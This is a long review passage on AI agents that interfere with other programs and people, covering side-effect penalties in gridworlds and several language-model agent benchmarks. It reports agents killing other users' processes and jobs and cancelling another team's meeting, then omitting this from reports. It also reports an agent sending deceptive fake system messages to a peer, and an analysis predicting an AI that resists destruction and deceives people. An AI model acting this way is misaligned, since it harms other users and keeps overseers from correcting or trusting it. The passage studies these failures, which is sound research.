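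They therefore recommended returning to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Under that baseline, closing the door removes the penalty, but so does putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent, so the baseline alone cannot distinguish repairing the agent's own damage from undoing what its user wanted. The 2020 experiments did not include the vase on the belt, so the results don't settle whether the recommended method avoids offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compared the same three baselines and chose stepwise inaction again.

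The meaning of "doing nothing" isn't always clear, either. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but a designer would need a different default for each kind of task. Calculating α-robustness for social laws relies on a similar default policy.

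### How a penalty can reward interference

Krakovna and colleagues turned the sushi problem into a formal definition in 2020. Let π′ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They assume that an agent should depart from π′ only to complete its task, and they call a departure for any other purpose interference. To detect a motive for it, they remove the task's reward and leave only the extra reward that is meant to prevent side effects. If W_π(s₀) is the total extra reward an agent can expect from policy π in the starting state s₀, there is an interference incentive when some policy π satisfies

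W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

An agent with no task would still have a reason to meddle. This sense of interference differs from leaving another agent worse off than it would be under a baseline, because it includes meddling that harms nobody and excludes damage that the agent does for the sake of its task. Krakovna and colleagues count such damage as a side effect.

Their simplest example has two states. In state 0 the sushi is on the belt, say, and in state 1 somebody has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1, but the agent can act to keep it in state 0. Suppose the unknown future task is equally likely to require either state, γ is 0.9 and the future-task reward has a weight of 1. Doing nothing then yields a total extra reward of 0.545, because only tasks that require state 1 remain possible. Keeping the world in state 0 yields 0.95, because both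 kinds of task remain possible. The agent's incentive to keep the world in state 0 disappears only if tasks that require state 0 are at most a tenth as likely as tasks that require state 1.

The same thing could happen on the shared disk. If A were about to delete its own old results, an agent B that wants to keep every future task possible would have a reason to stop A by locking the files.

To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could also complete it. When chance plays no part, the credit is the smaller of V, the agent's prospect of completing the task, and V′, the reference agent's prospect. The credit can never exceed V′, which the agent already earns by doing nothing, so it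 cannot earn more by meddling. Their proof covers only environments without chance events.

They then trained agents in several gridworlds. The vase in these tests stands on the shortest path. The box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it either into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or to a place where the agent can still move it. In the coin game, the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes on the way. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered or caused a side effect.

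| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes in the coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

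The reward for being able to return to the starting state failed in the coin game because coins disappear when the agent collects them. The agent lost that reward as soon as it collected its first coin, and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes.

### Harm compared with a default

Other researchers measure harm to people directly, instead of changes in the agent's options. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson compare how well off a person is when an AI system acts with how well off they would have been if it had not. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure value-laden. It requires a judgement about what makes someone well off, and a choice of default action to compare against. Suppose A expects a reward of 8 if B does nothing and 3 if B deletes A's files. If doing nothing is the default,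 the deletion does a harm of 5. If the default is that B spends the night repairing the files, and A would then expect 10, the deletion does a harm of 7 and doing nothing does a harm of 2.

The comparison can count too little or too much harm when several agents are involved. Suppose B and C both send a command to delete A's files, and either command would be enough. Without B's command, A would still have lost the files, so B did no harm by this measure, and neither did C. Now suppose B and C each write 20 GB, and A's job fails only because both did. The job would have finished if either one had not written, so each is responsible by this measure for the whole loss of 5. The total is then 10, twice what A lost.

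*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) discusses two standard ways of dividing such effects. One removes a single agent and measures the difference, which gives the totals of 0 and 10 above. The other, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over all the combinations of agents it could join, and would assign 2.5 each to B and C in both cases. The paper argues that existing methods blame the wrong agents because they take every feature of the environment into account, including those unrelated to the side effect.

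### Putting others' prospects into the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose future the agent considers. Their agent works alone until it finishes, and then others use the world it leaves behind. On its last step, it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s),

where r₁ is its own reward and F(s) measures how good the final state s is for others. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ determine how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. If α₂ is 0, the agent is entirely selfish; if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

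To calculate F, the agent needs a list of value functions V that others might have, and a probability P(V) for each. The list can represent several agents, or several guesses about one agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions:

- Expected value: F(s) = Σ P(V) V(s).
- Worst case: F(s) is the lowest V(s) among the value functions on the list.
- No worse than the start: F(s) = Σ P(V) min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

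Suppose the list contains one value function for A and one for another program, C, with equal probabilities. Each program's expected value at the start is 8.

| What B does | A's value | C's value | Expected value | Worst case | No worse than the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the disk as it found it | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Deletes A's files, which gives C more room | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
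| Clears up its own temporary files | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |

The expected-value version favours deleting A's files, because C gains more than A loses. The worst-case version favours clearing up. The last version gives no credit for improvements, so it rates clearing up the same as leaving the disk alone. It is the closest of the three to a bare non-interference principle, which forbids hindering others but doesn't require helping them.

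Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that even in this version, the agent's best policy might cause negative side effects and do just enough good to balance them. This is possible because the limit applies to each value function as a whole. If B deletes A's old results but speeds up A's current job by the same amount, A's value is still 8 and B receives no penalty. And if a single value function adds up the prospects of A and C, B can offset a loss to A with a gain to C.

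The last version also compares the final state with the starting state, the baseline that led to the stolen sushi. That problem doesn't arise in this set-up because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. If A were deleting its own files at the same time, B could again have a reason to stop A.

### A shared key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested these rewards in Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and access to a factory. The factory has only one key. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, so all the scores are negative.

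In the first experiment, the agents acted one after the other. With α₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive α₂, it put the key back before leaving. At higher values, it carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent, even though this took at least as much effort as it would have taken the next agent. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α₂.

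In the second experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the second agent followed fixed rules. The first agent's own coefficient, α₁, was 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

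The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Going second lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the first agent cares more about the other agent than about itself. Very little consideration therefore prevented almost all the damage in this case. This result depends on how little reward the first agent gave up by returning the key.

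The coefficients can also differ between agents, and caring more about one agent can then lead to interfering with another. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through agent 2's garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 gives agent 3 the same weight as itself in every case. If it gives agent 2 no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it takes a loss of 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too, because preventing damage to the garden now outweighs the losses to agents 1 and 3.

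### Swapping places

An agent that has no information about others' value functions could use its own as a guide. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) takes this approach, inspired by the golden rule. After each step, the agent imagines that it and the other agent have swapped places, and estimates how much reward it could expect in the other's position. It then chooses actions by a weighted average of its own prospects and those it imagines for the other, where the weight on its own prospects is called selfishness.

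In the first gridworld, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, their positions determine which one is harmed. A purely selfish robot often harmed the cat, which also removed the only danger to itself. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but eventually survived without harming the cat.

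The second gridworld has a robot, a human and nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 and leave the human nothing. If the robot took five and the human four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, which is 7.4 in total. The rewards were most equal when selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

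This method needs no list of value functions, but it assumes that the other agent wants what the robot wants. Fear of a fall may carry over from one agent to another, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket and a cat would not. In the disk example, B might conclude that A would welcome more free space, but A needs its old files. The researchers also programmed the swap by hand, and the robot knew where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight. A simple penalty of 100 for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but a designer can penalize only the harms she has thought of.

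### Preserving people's agency

In 2023, Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued that an AI system can do everything people intend and still be unsafe, because it may change what they intend. They wanted designers to protect people's long-term agency as a separate aim, and showed in simple simulations that systems which learn to recommend actions can reduce it. Their proposal protects what a person will still be able to do, whereas the empathic robot considers how well off the other agent would be. These can differ, because an AI that talked its user into wanting nothing could satisfy all her goals while leaving her with few choices.

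Yang and colleagues have since tried to measure this kind of loss when an assistant helps one user while a bystander is nearby. They use empowerment, which in their version is the number of bits of information that a person's actions give about the state of the world three steps later. If every action a bystander could take leads to the same result, her empowerment is zero. An assistant disempowers her if her total empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

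The experiments used random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid. Some assistants were trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
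|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse for the bystander. When an assistant could freeze her, its objective mattered most. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze her whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The other assistants already expected her to move at random, so they had less reason to stop her.

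The reference assistant in these experiments acts at random, and this affects who counts as disempowered. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. A random assistant would sometimes move the box and free her, but one that did nothing would also leave her trapped, so with inaction as the baseline, the trained assistant would count as having done her no harm.

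Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make human power the AI's whole objective. A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived their measure from a list of axioms. The AI considers a wide range of goals that people might have, without trying to learn which ones they do have. If C_g is a person's chance of reaching goal g, reduced for delay, that person's power with the suggested settings is

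I = log₂ Σ C_g².

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has a power of 3 bits. Squaring the chances favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. The power of the whole group is

P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ),

where h runs through the people and ξ controls how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. If ξ is 3, taking away one person's last bit of choice outweighs any gain to seven others who also have one bit each.

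This is still a goal, not a side constraint, so B would take one user's last bit of power to stop five others from losing theirs. The measure also ignores which goals a person can reach. Krakovna and colleagues raised a related objection in 2018 to penalties based on the agent's own empowerment. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might keep the same empowerment and so incur no penalty, even though the change would matter to a hungry customer.

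Heitzig and Potham analysed small models to predict how such an AI would behave. If people give a wrong command 10% of the time, for instance, it would typically ask for confirmation once before obeying. It would often let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also deceive people about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI would act this way only when doing so increases human power as the objective defines it. A supporter of non-domination would probably object to an AI that people cannot destroy, however much power it gives them. Their 2026 paper contains no experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

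### From grids to shared computers

Gridworlds let researchers isolate one motive at a time, as the sushi and vase examples show, but they also give agents information that they wouldn't have on a real computer. In Craft-World, the first agent learned with access to the second agent's value function. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate such functions by watching the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but they didn't test any of these methods. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may be rewarded for helping others when it is actually harming them. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales, in which case a caring coefficient of 1 has no clear meaning.

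The choice of penalty weight can depend on hidden knowledge too. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, and kept the one that did best on a score that included side effects and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score could use it as the reward. They used a more realistic method in 2020, choosing the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its task.

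The calculations also grow quickly, because relative reachability compares every possible state with every other. A directory of 60 files, each either present or deleted, has 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory in a version of the coin game with three boxes. The neural network could handle that version, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without any extra reward.

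Most of these studies also keep the other agents' behaviour fixed. The second agent in Craft-World always returns the key, and the bystander in Yang and colleagues' study never learns to avoid the assistant. People and programs that share a disk would adapt, perhaps by claiming space early or by exploiting an agent that always gives way.

Researchers have begun to apply side-effect penalties to agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested one on agents that do favours for each other at the risk of harming an absent team. The rate of harm in these cases fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

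## Tests of language-model agents that compete for resources

A gridworld agent acts on a reward that its designer has written out in full, whereas a language-model agent usually gets its task in a sentence or two, which may not mention the other programs on the machine. To find out how the agent treats those programs, researchers have to create a conflict and observe what it does.

Xie and colleagues tested this with ClashBench, which includes the case of the emptied Downloads folder. In each test, task A, the incumbent, is already running and holding a resource when an agent is asked to do task B, which needs the same resource. The agent commits destructive preemption if it gets the resource by stopping, overwriting, evicting or degrading task A.

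### How ClashBench works

Some of the conflicts are about capacity, like the one over the full disk. These include cases where B only runs too slowly when the two tasks share a resource. In others, the two claims are incompatible even though no capacity limit is exceeded. For example, two programs can't listen on the same network port, and two meetings can't use the same room at the same time.

Xie and colleagues built 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. Most involve resources such as files, ports, memory and database locks, but 20 come from everyday life and involve calendars, family cars or loyalty miles. A language model wrote each case, including a version of A that does measurable work. Xie and colleagues kept a case only if A's hold on the resource was what impeded B and an agent could complete a trial run without access to the grading scripts. The model could revise a failed case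 up to five times. Every run starts in a fresh sandbox.

They then tested 17 models in three programs that let a model read files and run commands: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Not every model ran in every program, so there were 30 combinations. The agents had the permissions to stop or change A and didn't need a user's approval for each command. The results use two measures:

- Successful preemption: B succeeds and A fails its health check. Scripts determine this automatically.
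- Deliberate interference: the agent intentionally acts against the resource that A holds, whether or not the attempt works. A language model judges this from the full record of the run. In a manual check of 50 cases, it was right 98% of the time.

An agent can interfere without success if A survives or B fails anyway. It can also break A by accident.

Both measures use a healthy A as the baseline and protect its running task because A got the resource first, regardless of whether A is entitled to it. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol needed a graphics processor (GPU) for a training job and found that another program had reserved 92% of it. The agent described that program as "intentionally idle" and shut it down. Some administrators would also have shut it down, but they would probably have told someone.

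### What the agents did

Agents given no instructions about other tasks deliberately interfered in 57.1% of runs and successfully preempted A in 44.5%. The rates varied considerably with the type of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Successful preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | Both tasks need the same port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Passive overwrite | B's settings replace A's without an error message | 69.4% | 54.3% |
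| Lease or lock | A holds a lock on a database | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Quota exhaustion | The disk has too little free space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic capacity | A and B slow each other down | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the lowest rate of successful preemption, 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max in the same program had the highest, 61.2%. Newer models were not always safer. In Claude Code, GLM-4.7 preempted A in 33.0% of runs and its successor, GLM-5.3, in 47.3%. But successful preemption requires the agent to finish B, so a weak agent can look safer than it is. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.3 deliberately interfered at much closer rates, 52.5% and 56.6%.

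At least one agent successfully preempted A in 203 of the 268 cases, including 16 of the 20 from everyday life. In one of the everyday cases, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. The only suitable room was taken, so it cancelled another team's recurring meeting and reported that the booking was complete.

Most of the agents that interfered knew there was a conflict, so failure to notice A doesn't explain most of the interference. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the runs in which they did not recognise it. The higher rate doesn't mean that recognition causes interference, because an agent usually has to find out what is holding a resource before it can take it.

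Even when the agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs, and stopped to leave the decision to the user in only 19.4%. Some agents described their actions as routine or reversible. One found that another process had locked a code repository, proposed to "clear the lock file and try again", and deleted a lock that was still in use. GLM-5.3 paused A's processes instead of killing them, on the grounds that this was less destructive, and resumed them later.

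The software that runs the model may also affect whether it interferes. When the same model faced the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, it interfered in only one of them 17.9% of the time, although the two programs' average interference rates were only 1.5 percentage points apart. In one conflict over a communication socket, the agent in Claude Code refused to stop A without authorisation, while the agent in OpenCode stopped it. Most combinations of model and program ran each case only once, so chance could explain some of these differences.

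### What instructions changed

Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with two instructions. In the protective one, they told the agent that it was in a shared container and asked it to "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". In the permissive one, they told it that the container was isolated and that it could kill or stop local processes if necessary.

The protective instruction reduced successful preemption by 5.85 percentage points, and the permissive one increased it by 6.05. Even with the protective instruction, agents preempted A in 38.2% of runs. Neither instruction much changed how often agents recognised the conflict, so the instructions seem to have affected what agents did about it. But each instruction changed both what the agent was allowed to do and whether it had reason to think that anyone else was using the machine, and the results cannot separate these effects.

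Xie and colleagues also audited the final reports from runs in which an agent had deliberately and successfully preempted A. In 31.9% of these reports, the agent claimed success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done to A. Even a vague phrase such as "freed the occupied resource" would have counted as disclosure. The rate was almost the same with each of the two instructions as with neither.

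The label "deceptive concealment" may be too strong for this, since it requires only an omission, and an agent that regarded deleting a lock as a routine step might leave it out without intending to deceive. The harm is much the same either way, because B's user doesn't know there is anything to repair or anyone to warn.

Xie and colleagues describe ClashBench as a stress test. Every run contains a conflict, so the 44.5% does not estimate how often agents destroy other work in ordinary use. The sandboxes also leave out much of what would govern a conflict in a real organisation, such as schedulers, company policies and people who can approve a request. Qwen3.8-27B judged both interference and concealment, and it was also one of the models tested. The manual checks found few errors, but they covered only 50 cases for each judgment, and Xie and colleagues say independent human checks would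 still be useful.

### Missing information or a missing constraint

Better ownership records would solve much of the problem if the agents in ClashBench preempted A because they couldn't tell whose it was and thought nobody needed it. If they would have preempted it anyway, they need a constraint against doing so.

Two of the published runs differ in whether the agent had identified what it was disrupting. GLM-5.3 had to save an audio file at a path where a live recorder was already writing. It read the existing file after the recording had grown, but called it a stale placeholder and replaced it. In the other run, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed GPU memory and at first blamed "stale GPU allocations". It then identified the processes as two training jobs and killed them both. A "live recording" label might well have saved the audio, but Qwen already had the equivalent information about the training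 jobs when it killed them.

Agents can also do a lot of harm when they lack information. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change that the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 38.8% of runs when the request was ambiguous, for instance because two of Alice's emails had the same subject, and in 8.4% of runs on the other tasks (15.2% overall). The agents had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests, so many of them guessed when they could have asked. A stricter policy of confirming before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for the three models tested with it, but their completion rate fell by 13–17 percentage points.

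*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives evidence for both explanations. When the task did not lead agents to the email that revealed a harm, they opened it in at most 6% of runs and did the harm in more than 90%. Agents opened the email in nine runs, and in eight of those they stopped. But *SEAM* also found that agents often went ahead after seeing the evidence and recognising the harm.

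On a real system, even a careful agent may be unable to find a resource's owner. According to *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026), ownership can only partly be inferred from the state of the machine. The record of who created a cloud resource often lists a temporary role or an automated pipeline instead of a person, so the paper's method searches the organisation's operational records for the owner.

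In ClashBench, a missing constraint seems to explain more of the results. Locks show that something is in use, but agents preempted A about as often when it held a lock or lease as when B could overwrite A's data without any warning. Most of the preemption also continued when agents were instructed to protect existing work, whoever owned it. Neither comparison is conclusive. A lock can be left over from a crashed program, and the types of conflict differ in other ways too. A better test would attach the owner's name and contact details to A in half of the runs and change nothing else.

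### Giving way to another model

A non-interference principle alone lets an agent keep everything it already holds. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models would give up some of what they held for another model. They define welfare regard as a tendency to take into account whether an action is good or bad for another being, for that being's own sake. They could not observe motives, so they measured behaviour that looks like welfare regard.

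The seven settings range from comforting a struggling agent to designing experiments on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to show regard for other agents' welfare 38% of the time on average, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 did so 27–32% of the time. In three of the settings, one agent holds all of a scarce resource and another has none.

| Setting | What the first agent holds | What the second agent needs | Result |
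|---|---|---|---|
| GPU queue | Just enough time for its own six jobs of 18 minutes | Time for six jobs of 3 minutes | The first agent gave up 21.9% of its jobs on average |
| Software testing | 48,000 units, exactly enough for its own six batches | 12,000 units for twelve small batches | It gave some capacity in 80.6% of runs |
| Purchasing | $12,382, with its own list costing $12,245 | $1,987 for eight cheap items | It paid for the second agent's list in 11.9% of runs |

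In both of the last two settings, a small sacrifice by the first agent would let the second finish everything. The instructions may explain why the results are so different. The purchasing agent had an assigned list to complete, and its brief warned that any money it gave away would not be available for its own items. The testing agent only had to do what the situation called for. In a further experiment, changing the description of Opus's role in the testing setting moved its rate of giving from one extreme to the other. The model therefore probably has no settled view of what it owes to others.

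The first agent held its resources legitimately and would have taken nothing from the second by keeping them, so these results are not evidence about interference. The direct evidence comes from the GPU queue, where agents made 153 attempts across 500 runs to cancel, hold, requeue or otherwise change each other's jobs. The scheduler's permissions blocked every attempt.

Each agent had a file that named the other agent and its model, so missing ownership information can't explain these attempts. Gemini tampered with its own jobs or the other agent's in 61% of its runs as the agent without GPUs and 18% as the agent with them. No other model did so in more than 11% of its runs in either role.

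Gemini also sent ten messages, disguised as system messages, that told the other agent to cancel its own jobs. The recipients generally realised who had sent them and refused. Permissions could not prevent this deception, because the agents were allowed to message each other, and Critch's measure of infiltration would not detect it. By Singh's criteria, however, an agent that cancelled its jobs because of such a message would not have validly consented.

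The purchasing setting also shows that a model may be uneven in deciding whom to protect. Opus gave money to GPT-5.5 in 51% of runs when Cassel and colleagues labelled GPT-5.5 as Opus, but gave money to another Opus in only 15% of runs when they labelled that Opus as GPT-5.5. When Opus designed experiments on other models, it expressed more concern for larger ones. If agents applied a non-interference principle this unevenly, the protection a user received could depend on which company's model she had chosen.

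Concern for other programs could also conflict with human oversight. Cassel and colleagues warn that an agent might try to shield other agents from monitoring, correction or shutdown if it regards these as harms. They observed no covert sabotage when they asked models to design experiments, although some models openly refused or added protections for the subjects. Nearly all their tests involve only two agents, so the results provide little evidence about larger groups.

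### One agent for everyone or one agent each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied larger groups with several users. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The tests covered five models and 77 scenarios in four environments, and the scenarios had too little of some resource to satisfy everyone. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could communicate.

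| Environment | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | Value of released code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
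| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

These are all group outcomes, and a group can do badly even when no agent interferes with another. In the computing environment, for example, many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

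But the same environment provides some of the clearest evidence on interference, because any agent could stop or shrink anyone's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human judgments.

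Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. The takeovers may not have caused the higher scores, but a designer who looked only at the total score would have had no reason to discourage them. The users whose jobs disappeared would probably have wanted them discouraged. Nozick's objection to talk of an overall social good applies almost unchanged, because the total doesn't show which users were harmed.

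The clinic shows the opposite danger, that agents may be too reluctant to disturb anyone. Its calendar was full, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by rescheduling a routine one. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. They did this for 75% of the patients who missed their deadline when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and for 57% when the facts came over several calls.

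Paliskara and colleagues then gave the agents instructions that included a rule to book urgent patients on the same day. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. A rule that protected every existing appointment would have made this impossible. The clinic needed a rule specifying when an agent may displace a patient and what it must then do for them.

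In the personal-assistant environment, agents overrode another user's request at least once in 65–77% of team episodes, depending on the model, for instance by removing a dish that someone had asked for. Missing information seems to have been a large part of the problem. The agent that placed the final order had been sent the request in 94–99% of episodes, but it had the request in view at the time of ordering in only 47–67%.

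Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that prevented an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns with the check, compared with 45.5% without it. Written rules against overriding others also helped but did not eliminate overrides.

The users in these scenarios could usually have reached a reasonable compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which they could not. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. As with Lybäck's two robots, extra resources could not reconcile their goals. Cassel and colleagues report that the agents sabotaged one another, and Paliskara and colleagues describe such conflicts as a "turf war".

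### When every agent keeps to its own job

Agents can also cause harm by leaving each other's work alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that share one goal, so no agent has a reason to take anything from another. Non-interference is attractive partly because people assume that things will go well if everyone stays within their own limits. The paper's results test that assumption, though they concern only group outcomes.

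In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to reach 95% the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 patients at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

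Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on a different task.

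Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, so they discovered fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they discovered one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 3.9 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found a dangerous mistake and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the difference, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. On the recommender task, the link was clear only for Opus 4.7.

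Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file in the project. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender task. All the tests used Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

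The programmers who ignored problems in others' modules were mostly following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond its assigned task can also cause harm. The safety lead avoids this dilemma because it has permission to change everyone's code from the start. In Hooker and Kim's terms, each programmer's plan already allows for these changes, so the lead can fix a colleague's module without interfering with that plan.

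## Deployed agents: written rules, incidents and technical isolation

The safety lead could rewrite a colleague's module because its manager had given written permission. AI developers try to settle such permissions in advance for all their users in public documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. If an agent deletes someone's files, a written rule lets her point to exactly what it did wrong. An agent's good character might protect her in a case that nobody foresaw, but it is harder for her to check.

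### What developers tell their agents

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from application developers and then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints in the context can override them. The October 29, 2026 version, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, keeps this hierarchy but arranges the guidance under five values, including harm minimisation and care.

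Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* is a shorter statement of principles for agents, with examples from its programming agent, Claude Code. The table compares it with OpenAI's rules and marks which of them are firm.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of authority | Firm: an agent may not leave the scope it agreed with its user. "No exceptions apply" (2025) | Firm until the user lifts it: Claude Code needs approval before it changes code or systems |
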